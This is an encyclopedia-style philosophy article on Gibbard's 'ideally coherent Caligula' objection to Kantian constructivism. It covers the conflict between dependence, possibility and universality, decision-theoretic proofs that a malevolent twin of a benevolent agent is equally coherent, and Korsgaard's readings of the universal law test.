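# The ideally coherent Caligula as an objection to Kantian constructivism

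## Reasons, constructivism and three claims that cannot all be true

The ideally coherent Caligula is an imaginary agent whom philosophers use to test theories about reasons for action. He is named after the Roman emperor remembered as a sadistic tyrant, and his only aim is the suffering of other people. He knows all the relevant facts and is perfectly consistent. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard devised him as an objection to Kantian constructivism, the view that anyone who values anything is committed to moral reasons and would be inconsistent to reject them. Caligula values something but seems to have no such commitment. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent like him is possible, and about what follows if he is.

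### Reasons for acting

The dispute concerns normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of doing something, as opposed to ones that merely explain why someone did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a corrupt finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The company's profits explain what she did, but they do not count in favour of the tax. The reduction in child obesity it will bring may well count in its favour, even if this played no part in her decision. Philosophers agree that Caligula tortures people because he wants them to suffer, but they dispute whether anything counts in favour of his stopping.

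A normative reason can be weak, and other reasons can outweigh it. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, even when the embarrassment it would cause makes it better to keep quiet. So the claim that Caligula has a reason not to torture is fairly modest, since it leaves open how much the reason weighs and whether he would ever act on it. Denying that he has any such reason is a far stronger claim.

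Many reasons depend on what a person cares about. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, Ronnie wants to dance, and there will be dancing at a party, which gives him a reason to go. The same fact gives no such reason to someone who hates dancing. Ronnie has his reason even if nobody has told him about the dancing, so it depends on both what he values and how the world is.

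### The practical standpoint and its coherence

An agent's practical standpoint is his values taken together, as the point of view from which he decides what to do. Valuing, in this sense, is more than wanting. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, quotes the philosopher Sharon Street on the difference. A person can simply want a doughnut, but she can also experience the fact that a friend lent her a car two months ago as counting in favour of helping that friend now. Attitudes of this second, more structured kind make up most of a standpoint, and they can follow from or conflict with one another.

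Street's example of clashing judgments appears in *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout on her work. Someone judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, that getting on a plane is the only way to do it, and that she has no reason at all to get on a plane. According to Street, nobody can hold these three judgments at the same time in full awareness. The same would be true for any other destination or aim, however vile.

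Philosophers call a requirement formal when it places no limit on what an agent values. An agent is formally coherent when his beliefs, values and intentions are consistent and he takes the means to his ends. A coherent villain, of whom Caligula is the best-known example, is fully informed and formally coherent but has cruel or criminal values.

### Realism and constructivism

Ronnie's reason depends on what he values. Whether all reasons do is a version of the question in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, following Street, gives a secular counterpart: do we take certain features of the world to be reasons because they are reasons, or are they reasons because we take them to be?

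Robust realism is the view that some truths about reasons do not depend on what anyone values or on what follows from valuing. A robust realist therefore thinks that people who believe cruelty is to be avoided are, at their best, recognising a reason that already existed. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) similarly describes realism as the view that moral claims bind us if they are true, and that they are true if they correctly describe "intrinsically normative entities or facts".

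Constructivists, by contrast, hold that what follows from a practical standpoint determines which claims about reasons are true, and that no facts about reasons are independent of every such standpoint. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes Street's 2008 definition. On that definition, what makes something a reason for an agent is that the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of his other judgments about reasons. An agent can still be wrong about his reasons, because he may not know a relevant fact, as Ronnie might not know about the dancing, or may fail to notice what his own values imply.

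John Rawls, the American political philosopher, introduced the word "constructivism" into moral theory in his 1980 lectures on "Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), he thought that citizens who each appeal to an independent moral truth reach a political stalemate, with every side accusing the others of failing to see it. He proposed instead that the principles of justice are the ones that free and equal people would agree on if none of them knew who they were or what they most cared about. Rawls held that there are no facts about justice apart from that procedure.

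Caligula is no threat to Rawls's theory, because Rawls builds fairness into the situation in which people choose. But the theory explains reasons of justice by appeal to the reasons that free and equal citizens have when they set out to agree on fair terms, and it does not explain what it is for them to have those reasons. Even a realist could accept it. A constructivist who wants to explain every reason cannot start by assuming some, since those would also need explaining. He has only formal conditions to work with, such as consistency and coherence (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He cannot rule out cruel values at the start, so he must either show that they fail a formal test or accept the reasons they generate.

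Korsgaard took up this more ambitious project in her 1992 lectures, which ask what justifies the claims that morality makes on us. She calls this the normative question. An account of how moral practices arose does not answer it. Suppose that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line, an idea Korsgaard takes from the eighteenth-century satirist Bernard Mandeville. Anyone who came to believe this would reasonably ask why she should give up her heart's desire for the sake of virtue. Korsgaard's own answer appeals to autonomy. People can step back from their impulses and ask whether to act on them. Korsgaard argues that this capacity gives a person a kind of authority over herself, and that moral laws bind her because they are laws of her own will.

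Korsgaard has called her position "procedural realism", which can be confusing. In the doctoral thesis *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, Barros (2019) distinguishes two claims that philosophers call "realism". The first is that there is a single truth about what all agents ought to do in similar circumstances, whatever their values. The second is that moral facts hold independently of what anyone values, judges or desires. Korsgaard accepts the first claim but rejects the second. Robust realists accept the second, which separates them from every constructivist.

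### The Kantian and Humean versions

Constructivists disagree about how much formal coherence determines an agent's reasons. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, argued for defining constructivism by the practical standpoint and classified varieties of the view. The most important division in this classification is over whether the formal requirements lead everyone to the same reasons.

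Kantian constructivism is the version of constructivism on which moral reasons follow from the standpoint of any rational agent, whatever else he values. It is named after Immanuel Kant, who held that reason itself requires everyone who can reason to act only on principles that could serve as laws for all. Kantian constructivists hope to derive familiar moral reasons in this way, such as reasons to keep promises, help others and not harm them.

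According to Humean constructivism, an agent's reasons depend on the particular values he happens to start with. David Hume thought that reason finds the means to our ends but does not set those ends, a more limited role than Kant gave it. For a Humean constructivist, two people can be equally informed and coherent and still have very different reasons, because they started with different values.

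Walden contrasts Street's view with Korsgaard's using the example of a person who can remain indifferent to the suffering of others coherently and with full self-awareness. On Street's view, there is no ground for saying that she has a reason to ease that suffering, whereas Korsgaard holds that she is committed to more than she realises simply by using practical reason.

### The three claims

The quarrel over Caligula comes from three claims, each of which has some appeal.

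- *Dependence*: what follows from an agent's own practical standpoint, together with the non-normative facts, fixes what reasons he has.
- *Possibility*: there could be an agent whose standpoint, fully informed and coherent, yields no reason against torture.
- *Universality*: every possible agent has reason not to torture for fun.

A non-normative fact is one that is not itself about what anyone should do, such as the fact that a party will have dancing or that a blow will break a bone. Dependence is similar to a view found outside constructivism. The English philosopher Bernard Williams held that agents have a reason only if they could reach it by sound deliberation from the motivations they already have. Philosophers call such a reason an internal reason.

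The three claims conflict, and the proof is short.

1. Suppose that Possibility is true. Then there could be an agent whose informed and coherent standpoint yields no reason against torture. Call him Caligula.
2. Dependence applies to every possible agent, so it applies to Caligula. He has only the reasons that follow from his standpoint and the non-normative facts. No reason against torture follows from them. So Caligula has no reason not to torture for fun.
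3. Universality also applies to every possible agent. So Caligula does have a reason not to torture for fun.
4. Caligula both has such a reason and lacks it, which is impossible. At least one of the three claims is false.

A merely possible Caligula is enough to bring Dependence and Universality into conflict, because both claims cover all possible agents. Someone who claimed only that every actual human being has reason not to torture could accept the other two claims without contradiction.

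The proof works only if Dependence covers all of an agent's reasons. If Dependence were only the claim that people's values give them some of their reasons, a realist could accept it and add that there are others. The proof also requires that Caligula's standpoint give him no reason at all against torture. If he had even a faint reason to stop, one that his love of cruelty easily outweighed, he would not be an exception to Universality.

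Any two of the claims can be true together, but they then imply that the third is false. So a philosopher cannot settle the matter by rejecting the claim she likes least without examining the other two, because keeping those two commits her to a definite view about Caligula.

Universality rests on two ideas about morality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) discusses using the example of Hitler. The first is that some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever they want. The second is moral rationalism, the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so that a fully rational agent would recognise them. The encyclopedia uses a weaker form of moral rationalism, on which an act is wrong for someone only if there is a reason for them not to do it. On this view, if torture for fun is wrong for everyone, then everyone has a reason not to torture for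 fun.

A philosopher can therefore deny Universality without calling Caligula's conduct permissible. Philippa Foot argued in 1972 that an act can be wrong even if the person doing it has no reason to refrain. On that view, Caligula acts wrongly even though he has no reason to stop. Others reject the idea that the same acts are wrong for everyone. Relativists such as Gilbert Harman hold that moral duties vary with features of the agent, and error theorists such as J. L. Mackie hold that moral claims are systematically false because they presuppose reasons that do not exist.

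### Which claim each party gives up

Kantian constructivists reject Possibility. They can admit that cruel people exist and that some of them are clever and calm, but they hold that such a person's standpoint would yield a reason against torture if he had all the facts and all his attitudes were coherent. Korsgaard defends this with a form of constitutivism, the view that some norms bind agents because following them, or trying to, is part of being an agent. She uses the example of a house. A house is meant to provide shelter, so one that cannot shelter anyone falls short of a standard that comes from its being a house. Korsgaard thinks that agents are likewise subject to standards that come from being agents, and that moral standards are among them.

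Michael Smith's view offers another route to the same rejection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith expects that all agents would converge on the same desires if they had full information and resolved the conflicts among their desires. If he is right, a Caligula who met these conditions would no longer have Caligula's desires. Richard Joyce replies that the desires an agent would end up with depend on the ones he started with. Their disagreement shows that Possibility is contested even among philosophers who connect reasons closely with motivation.

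Humean constructivists reject Universality. They grant that Caligula is possible, keep Dependence, and conclude that he has no reason not to torture people. They need not say the same about anyone else. Most people's values may well give them strong reasons against cruelty.

Robust realists reject Dependence. They can agree with the Humeans that Caligula is possible and that nothing in his standpoint counts against torture. But they say he has a reason to stop, whether or not he sees it or cares about it.

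Some expressivists also reject Dependence. Expressivism is the view that moral and normative statements express attitudes or plans and do not primarily describe facts. Gibbard and Simon Blackburn are both expressivists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Blackburn sides with the realists on the question from the *Euthyphro* but rejects their account of what a moral judgment is. An expressivist can therefore say that Caligula has a reason to stop, whatever he values, and explain this statement as the expression of an attitude towards what he does.

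### Two arguments from one case

Philosophers use Caligula in two different arguments. The first, against Kantian constructivism, combines Possibility with Dependence, which Kantians themselves accept. Together these imply that Universality is false, so Kantians cannot have the morality they wanted, one that binds every agent and comes only from agents' own standpoints. Humeans accept this argument, and it is one of their main reasons for being Humeans.

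The other argument is against constructivism as such. It combines Possibility with Universality and concludes that Dependence is false. It applies to Humeans too, because they accept Dependence, and many philosophers consider the Humean verdict on Caligula a serious problem for the theory. This argument requires more than the one against the Kantians, because its defender must be entitled to assume that Caligula has a reason not to torture, which Humeans deny.

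Both arguments need Possibility, so a Kantian who could find a hidden inconsistency in every seemingly coherent villain would answer both. The Humean could no longer use such a villain to argue that moral reasons depend on a person's starting values, and the realist could no longer use one to argue that some reasons do not come from any standpoint.

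## How the coherent villain is built and what formal consistency asks of him

We can easily describe an agent who is fully informed, coherent and cruel, but that does not show that such an agent is possible. A novelist can describe a mathematician who finds the largest prime number, even though no such number exists and supposing that it does leads to a contradiction. Whether Caligula is impossible in the same way depends on what his inventors stipulate about him and on what consistency requires.

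### From Gibbard to Street

Some writers trace Caligula to Gibbard's book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), which also discusses a perfectly coherent woman with anorexia who would rather starve to death than have an ordinary figure. Others cite Gibbard's *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), a review of the lectures in which Korsgaard tried to show that a consistent agent is committed to morality. Barros reports that Caligula's single policy in life, in this review, is to maximise the suffering of others.

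Street took up the case in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) and again in *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012), which defended the Humean version of constructivism. Gibbard had used Caligula against Korsgaard, whereas Street accepted him as a possible agent with the reasons his values give him. Guardo describes Street's Caligula as having conclusive reasons to torture others for fun.

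The coherent Caligula has to value cruelty, not merely feel an urge to be cruel. He takes the fact that something would hurt people to count in favour of doing it. A Caligula who felt an urge to hurt people but regarded it as a nuisance would, on Street's view, have no reason to indulge it.

Caligula also knows every relevant non-normative fact, including what his tortures feel like to his victims. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, suggests that the best conditions for forming plans include full information, vividly taken in, and an alert and dispassionate frame of mind. So Caligula cannot be drunk, enraged or deceived about the people he hurts. His information does not include facts about reasons. Realists and Humeans disagree about whether there is a reason he is missing, so including such facts would assume an answer to the question the case is meant to test.

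Having only one aim protects Caligula from conflicts among his values. A man who loves both cruelty and his daughter may judge the same act to be both required and forbidden. Someone with a single aim can at worst face a tie, when two acts would serve it equally well. Gibbard's account of planning allows for ties, since it treats either act as okay and the agent just picks one.

The last stipulation is that Caligula's values are stable. Neta, in *Coherence*, describes a man called Vacillating Vanya, who prefers chocolate to vanilla until he orders chocolate, then prefers vanilla until he switches his order. Vanya's preferences may be coherent at every moment, but they are incoherent over time, and he can never be satisfied with what he chooses. A Caligula who tortured people at night and felt remorse every morning would be in a similar position. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*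 (2009) discusses a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. If his preferences changed every Tuesday, his earlier and later selves would in effect be trying to defeat each other's plans. Stipulating stable values prevents an opponent from replying that Caligula's remorseful morning self gives him a reason against torture.

Philosophers disagree about why stability matters. Lenman (2009), in *The Politics of the Self*, quotes C. I. Lewis's description of consistency as "the adherence throughout to what we have accepted". Barros argues that past values do not bind a person merely because he once held them, and that what counts is whether he holds them now. Caligula meets both standards because his past and present values are the same.

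### Two Caligulas

Philosophers describe Caligula's aim in different ways, and an argument that defeats one version of him can fail against another. The *self-serving Caligula* wants to enjoy torturing others while staying safe himself. The *impartial Caligula* wants there to be as much suffering as possible, whoever suffers. Torturing "for fun" suggests the self-serving version. The policy in Gibbard's review, maximising the suffering of others, is closer to the impartial version but leaves out Caligula's own pain. The impartial Caligula counts his own pain too, so he would give up his place to a more efficient torturer even if he became the next victim. The difference matters when Kantians ask whether he could want everyone to act as he does.

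Whether Caligula is self-serving or impartial also affects what Possibility requires. The self-serving Caligula has ordinary reasons for restraint whenever torture is risky. Officers of the real Caligula's own guard murdered him after less than four years in power. Fear of assassination is not a moral reason, but it is still a reason not to torture, so the case needs a situation in which he is safe. The impartial Caligula cares about his safety only as a means, because he has to be alive to torture. But he has a reason to spare one prisoner if that would let him torture two others, so his case needs a torture that does not prevent a greater one.

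### Consistent beliefs

Some formal requirements concern belief. A person should not believe both a claim and its denial, or reject what she knows to follow from her other beliefs. Her degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability, and she should revise them correctly when she gets new evidence. Neta argues that anyone who violates such a requirement relies on luck to avoid ruin, and illustrates this with bets on a coin.

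Suppose that a woman thinks heads and tails equally likely on each of two tosses. She should regard fifty cents as a fair price for two bets together, one that pays a dollar if both tosses land heads and another that pays fifty cents if the first lands tails. She buys them. The first toss lands heads, and for no good reason her confidence that the second will land heads drops to 40 per cent. She now thinks forty cents is a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the second toss lands heads. If she sells one at that price, she ends up ten cents down whichever way the second toss goes. She would have broken even if the first toss had landed tails, so her bets could lose her money but could not make her any.

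Caligula can avoid this as well as anyone. If he gambled with victims instead of cents, he would lose victims by changing his confidence carelessly, so he has good reason to keep his beliefs coherent.

One requirement on Neta's list is that nobody ought to desire something while believing that it would not be good. If this is a genuine requirement, it rules out a villain who agrees that suffering is in no way good and wants it anyway. Caligula can satisfy it by believing that suffering is good. Nearly everyone else thinks this belief is false, but consistency only requires that it fit his other attitudes, and it does.

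### Means and ends

Caligula must also take the means to his ends, like the traveller in Street's example who has to get to Rome. If he wanted to torture a prisoner in a locked cell and saw no reason to get the key, he would be making a mistake.

Neta calls such requirements wide-scope, meaning that they prohibit combinations of attitudes. The Caligula without a key can make his attitudes consistent by giving up his plan to torture the prisoner, but fetching the key would work just as well. The means-end requirement does not favour the humane solution, so a critic who catches a villain in this kind of inconsistency has not yet given him a reason to stop being cruel.

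### Transitive preferences

Preferences are transitive when a person who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. Suppose Caligula prefers branding a prisoner to whipping him, whipping him to starving him, and starving him to branding him. A jailer has orders to starve the prisoner. Caligula pays the jailer a coin to whip him instead, a second coin to brand him instead, and a third to go back to starving him. Caligula has now spent three coins, and the jailer has the same orders as at the start.

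He can get out of this circle by changing just one of the three preferences. The impartial Caligula never gets into it, because he ranks tortures by how much suffering they cause. If one amount is larger than a second and the second is larger than a third, the first is larger than the third, so his ranking is transitive.

### Why every benevolent agent has a malevolent twin

Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, combines transitivity with further conditions and extends them to uncertain outcomes. Gibbard's lectures describe a tradition that began with Frank Ramsey and continued with Leonard Savage. If a person's choices satisfy certain conditions, she chooses as if she had put a number on every outcome and were maximising *expected value*, which is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. The conditions guarantee only that such a scale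 of numbers exists. Gibbard points out that it need not measure pleasure, as the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham supposed it should.

Caligula ranks outcomes with more suffering as better. The conditions permit this ranking, which is easiest to see in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version of the theory, where the probabilities are known.

Call any assignment of probabilities to outcomes a *lottery*. Write A ≽ B when the agent likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B, and A ≻ B when she strictly prefers A. Write kA + (1 − k)C for a lottery that gives a chance k of playing A and otherwise leads to C. The four conditions, or axioms, are these:

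- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Continuity*: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities k and m, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that kA + (1 − k)C ≻ B ≻ mA + (1 − m)C. Roughly, no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it decides the choice.
- *Independence*: for any C and any k strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when kA + (1 − k)C ≽ kB + (1 − k)C. Mixing both options with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

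If an agent satisfies all four axioms, we can define a twin whose preferences, written ≽\*, reverse hers: A ≽\* B exactly when B ≽ A. The twin also satisfies the axioms.

1. *Completeness.* For any A and B, the original agent has A ≽ B or B ≽ A. So the twin has B ≽\* A or A ≽\* B.
2. *Transitivity.* Suppose A ≽\* B and B ≽\* C. Then B ≽ A and C ≽ B. Since the original preferences are transitive, C ≽ A, which means A ≽\* C.
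3. *Continuity.* Suppose A ≻\* B ≻\* C. Then C ≻ B ≻ A. By continuity for the original agent, there are k and m with kC + (1 − k)A ≻ B ≻ mC + (1 − m)A. Turned around, this gives (1 − m)A + mC ≻\* B ≻\* (1 − k)A + kC. So the twin satisfies continuity, with the probabilities 1 − m and 1 − k.
4. *Independence.* A ≽\* B holds exactly when B ≽ A. By independence for the original agent, that holds exactly when kB + (1 − k)C ≽ kA + (1 − k)C, which is the same as kA + (1 − k)C ≽\* kB + (1 − k)C.

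If numbers u represent the original agent's values, −u represents her twin's. Only an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes is her own twin. If the original agent always prefers less suffering, whoever suffers, her twin always prefers more. He is the impartial Caligula, and he is exactly as consistent as she is. The two can share all their beliefs about the world.

Exactly reversing an ordinary kind person's preferences would produce someone who wants to be hurt himself, which the self-serving Caligula does not. His coherence follows from a more general fact, that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if he assigns numbers to outcomes, whatever the numbers are, and maximises their expected value. Suppose he gains one point for each hour he spends torturing people and loses a hundred if his enemies catch him. Ten hours of torture with a 5 per cent risk of capture are worth 10 −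 5 = 5 points, so he goes ahead. With a 20 per cent risk they are worth 10 − 20 = −10, so he stays at home. Both choices are selfish and cruel, but they satisfy every axiom because they maximise his expected points.

### One victim or a chance of ten

Suppose two agents must choose between an option that certainly produces one victim and an option with a 20 per cent chance of ten victims and an 80 per cent chance of none. The benevolent agent's utility is minus the number of victims, and the malevolent agent's is the number of victims.

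| Option | Expected victims | Benevolent agent | Malevolent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One victim for certain | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 20 per cent chance of ten | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | −2 | 2 |

The benevolent agent compares −1 with −2 and chooses the certain victim. The malevolent agent compares 1 with 2 and chooses the gamble. They agree about the probabilities and the arithmetic, and each chooses correctly given what he or she values. If the malevolent agent chose the certain victim, he would be making a mistake, even though that choice would be better for other people.

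A different Caligula could consistently prefer the certain victim, perhaps because each additional victim matters less to him than the one before. But suppose he also prefers a 10 per cent chance of ten victims to a 50 per cent chance of one, which are the same two options with their probabilities halved. He then violates independence, because halving the probabilities mixes each option with the same even chance of no victims. Many people choose this way when the prizes are money. To become consistent, Caligula would have to change one of his two choices, and neither change would make him less cruel.

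Critics dispute whether independence is a requirement of reason. Gibbard discusses an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which you have to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver but can pay to remove one bullet. Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four. Orthodox decision theory implies the opposite. The four-bullet game gives the same chances of death as a two-stage game in which you first face three bullets with no way out and then, if you survive, face two bullets that you can pay to remove. Removing one of four bullets is therefore worth as much as removing both bullets when there are only two, which is surely worth more than removing a single one.

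Gibbard accepts the orthodox view that consistency requires independence, but acknowledges that experts disagree. The disagreement does not affect whether Caligula can be consistent, because he can satisfy independence if it is required.

### Is consistency too thin?

Gibbard argues against Korsgaard that consistency requires too little to yield morality. In his lectures, plans are incoherent when no complete plan for living, covering every contingency, could include them all. Someone who plans to be both in Berkeley and on top of Mount Kenya today, but believes she cannot be in both places, has to change a plan or a belief. Caligula plans to do whatever causes the most suffering in any situation he might face. That plan covers every contingency and his other plans all follow from it, so his plans are coherent in this sense.

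According to Gibbard, many different answers to moral questions are coherent, so we cannot choose among them by coherence alone. Planning has to start from what he calls intuitions, which are considerations that a person confidently weighs for or against an action on no further ground. Gibbard, for example, counts the chance that he would suffer as a reason not to do something. Caligula counts the chance that someone else will suffer as a reason to go ahead, also on no further ground. Since both are starting points, neither man can accuse the other of a mistake in reasoning.

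A Kantian can accept all of this mathematics. Korsgaard does not think that the axioms of decision theory are the only requirements on an agent, and Neta's account of coherence suggests why there might be others. Neta argues that philosophers have failed to define coherence without mentioning rationality, and proposes that coherence includes every wide-scope requirement of rationality except those that merely follow from a narrower one. If so, meeting a handful of conditions does not show that Caligula is coherent, because rationality may require more.

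But a Kantian still has to say what the missing requirement is and show that it is more than a moral demand under another name. The reversal result also limits what it could be, because if a condition holds of an agent's twin whenever it holds of the agent, the impartial Caligula fails it only if his benevolent twin does too. The requirement has to be one that the benevolent twin can meet and Caligula can't, perhaps because of how it connects one person's standpoint with another's. The richer ideas of coherence that Kantians propose are attempts to find such a requirement.

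### Is the case only verbally possible?

The proof shows that there is a consistent set of preferences for Caligula to have, but not that a mind could have them. An opponent can therefore object that such a person can be described but could not exist, because nobody could really understand another person's agony and value it for its own sake.

To show that Caligula is incoherent, the opponent would have to derive a contradiction from his description together with some truth about what it is to value something or to be an agent. Finding him hard to imagine would not be enough, since many people find him hard to imagine because they have never met anyone like him. Nor does a Humean show that he is coherent by finding him easy to imagine, since people who have not seen the proof have no trouble imagining a largest prime.

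In trying to imagine a case, we can also replace it with a different one. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* argues that Street does this with the man who is indifferent to the pain he will feel on Tuesdays. She makes him seem sane by supposing that on Tuesdays he becomes detached from pain, like a monk walking on hot coals. But then his pain may not be as bad on Tuesdays, and he may just have the ordinary preference for pain that does not make him suffer. We can change Caligula's case in similar ways. If we picture him in a rage, or barely aware that his victims are people, he is easier to fault, but he is no longer calm or fully informed. If we picture him as believing that his victims deserve to suffer, he is easier to understand, but he now cares about a kind of justice.

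Real tyrants may not supply an example of the ideally coherent Caligula. In the comments below *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a blog post on Street's theory, the post's author suggests that Humeans might dismiss Caligula as a philosophical parlour game, and that the big challenge is finding a real person who fits the description. Barros considers it virtually impossible to find anyone with completely coherent values and judgments. The Roman emperor certainly does not fit the description. Ancient accounts of him, most of them hostile, say that he loved his sister Drusilla and wanted people to worship him as a god, so cruelty was not his only aim.

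Possibility is a claim about possible agents, so one real coherent villain would prove it, but the lack of one does not refute it. That lack may still explain why people find the case suspicious. Barros points out that we routinely check people's claims for consistency when we disagree with them about values, and conjectures that part of our reaction to Caligula comes from expecting him to fail this check. If so, some of our dissatisfaction should fade once we accept that he passes. Barros adds that this needs testing, and doubts that all of the dissatisfaction would disappear.

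The inconsistencies of actual tyrants would support the Kantian only if removing those inconsistencies also removed the cruelty. A dictator might have his rivals tortured, condemn torture by foreign governments, and believe that there is no relevant difference between the two. He could become consistent either by ending his own use of torture or by ceasing to condemn the foreign governments, and none of the formal requirements above determines which he should choose.

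## Whether Caligula could will his principle as a universal law

Decision theory cannot distinguish the impartial Caligula from his benevolent twin, because it applies to one agent's preferences at a time. Kant proposed a test that takes other people into account, the Formula of Universal Law, which requires us to act only on a maxim that we can at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is a person's own principle of action, and for the test it should state both his purpose and his planned action.

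To apply the test, an agent imagines a world in which everyone with his purpose acts on his maxim, and asks whether he can will that world while also acting on the maxim himself. Sometimes he cannot conceive of such a world without contradiction, which is called a *contradiction in conception*. Kant's example is a man who borrows money on a promise to repay that he knows he cannot keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he could not borrow money by making one. In other cases the agent can conceive of the world but cannot will it, which is called a *contradiction in the will*. Kant's example is a man who never helps others. Kant thinks that nobody can will a world without help, since everyone has ends that may require it.

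John Stuart Mill complained that Kant finds no contradictions, and shows only that universal immorality would have consequences that "no one would choose to incur". Caligula makes this complaint more serious, because he might choose to incur them. Korsgaard (1985) argues in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* that a Kantian cannot reply by defining a rational being as one who opposes bad consequences, because that would assume the connection between reason and morality that Kant was trying to prove.

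### Three kinds of contradiction

Korsgaard distinguishes three readings of the contradiction in conception. On the *logical* reading, universal use of a maxim makes the act itself impossible. This reading rules out false promises because promising is a practice that dies out if everyone abuses it. Korsgaard calls acts that depend on a practice conventional and contrasts them with natural acts such as killing, which depend only on the laws of nature. She imagines parents who, to get enough sleep, kill children who cry at night more than average. Killing would still be possible however many parents did this. Torture is also a natural act. It requires a body that can feel pain and someone willing to cause it, and no amount of torture would abolish either.

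On the *teleological* reading, a maxim fails if it conflicts with a natural purpose. Kant argued this way against suicide from self-love, since he took the function of self-love to be preserving life. One could argue similarly that pain exists to warn us of injury and that torturers misuse it. But Korsgaard points out that a suicidal person is not committed to the purpose of self-love and can consistently will to be rid of it. Likewise, Caligula is not committed to the natural purpose of pain. The Kant scholar H. J. Paton proposed instead that a rational agent wills a harmony of all human purposes, which torture disrupts. Korsgaard agrees that, on Kant's view, reason aims at such a harmony, but she thinks that only morality tells us how to achieve it, so we cannot start from that harmony to work out what is moral.

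Korsgaard defends the *practical* reading, on which a maxim fails if its purpose would be frustrated in a world where everyone used the same means to achieve it. For Kant, willing an end involves seeing yourself as its cause, and so includes willing the means. Someone who wills to get money by a false promise also wills a world in which such a promise would get him nothing. This reading suits an argument against Caligula because it relies on a requirement he already accepts, that he take the means to his ends.

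### The sadist who wants to be safe

The self-serving Caligula, who wants to stay safe, seems to fail on the practical reading. If everyone with a taste for cruelty tortured whomever they could, his own guards might torture him. He can enjoy himself only because the people around him hold back. Korsgaard's example is someone second in line for a job who considers murdering the favourite. If murder were the standard way to get a job, anyone who wanted his job would murder him, and he has to be alive to hold it. She adds, following Mill, that nothing is worth much to us if a stronger person can take it away a moment later.

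Whether this argument works against Caligula depends on what he wants. Korsgaard admits that it does not work against someone who kills for revenge. Such a killer may also hope to get away with it, but he has his revenge even if he is caught. If Caligula wants a lifetime of torturing people in comfort, he needs security to achieve his end, so his maxim fails. If he wants one evening of cruelty and would merely prefer to survive it, universal torture need not frustrate the purpose in his maxim. Kleingeld (2018), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, also doubts that secure possession is always part of a murderer's purpose.

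Caligula might also adopt a narrower maxim, such as torturing his subjects whenever he is an absolute ruler with a loyal guard. If every such ruler did the same, he would still be safe, because his guards and subjects are not absolute rulers. Though narrow, the maxim mentions no particular person, so it can apply to everyone. A Kantian can object that the maxim misstates his reason, because he tortures people for enjoyment and not because he is emperor. But his power is part of his plan, because he would not dare to torture anyone without it. The Kantian therefore needs a rule for deciding which parts of a plan belong in the maxim.

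Caligula might still fail the other half of the test. Kleingeld discusses Barbara Herman's argument about people who kill whenever it is necessary to get what they want. Herman thinks that a world of such people is conceivable, but that nobody can will it, because anyone who wills anything must will the conditions of his own continued agency. One of these conditions is that other people treat his existence as a limit on what they may do. This argument would also apply to the sadist with plans for a single evening.

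Herman worried that a contradiction in the will is too weak to rule out every killing for convenience. Kant associates such contradictions with duties like helping others, which leave us some choice about when to act. If the duty not to kill for convenience were of this kind, an occasional murder might be permissible. Kleingeld replies that we may choose when to help, but we may never act on a maxim of not helping. A medical student who spends a week revising in a remote place might help nobody, yet she is still committed to helping people and would look after an injured hiker who came to her door. Likewise, if Caligula's maxim produces a contradiction in the will, he may not act on it even once.

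### What failing the test would prove

Even if the self-serving Caligula cannot will his principle as a universal law, his attitudes may still be consistent, because he wants to torture others and wants them not to torture him. Korsgaard notes that a contradiction in the universal version of a maxim does not prove that the maxim itself is contradictory. Caligula contradicts himself only if he has to will that everyone act as he does.

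Korsgaard argues that Caligula has to will his principle as a universal law, and compares reasons with causes. If one event is sufficient to cause another, the connection must hold universally. Likewise, if a purpose is a sufficient reason for an act, it must be so for everyone. But Caligula can accept this and still not want other people to act on their reasons. A bidder at an auction can admit that her rival has as good a reason to bid as she has, and still hope that he stays at home.

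Korsgaard later conceded part of this point. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* quotes a passage from *The Sources of Normativity* in which she says that her argument from freedom does not settle whom an agent's law must cover. If the law covers only his own life, he is "some sort of egoist". It is the moral law only if it covers every rational being. On this argument alone, the self-serving Caligula can therefore live by a law of his own without accepting the moral law. Korsgaard offers a further argument from the value of humanity.

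### The impartial Caligula

The impartial Caligula's maxim is to cause as much suffering as possible, whoever suffers. If everyone adopted this maxim, he would have millions of helpers. In discussing Raskolnikov, the murderer in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, *Korsgaard on Mill, Kant, Griffith, and Williams on Raskolnikov's Crime* reports an argument that killing harmful people to make everyone happier would defeat itself if everyone did it, since people would live in fear. That fear would further the impartial Caligula's aim, because it is a form of suffering.

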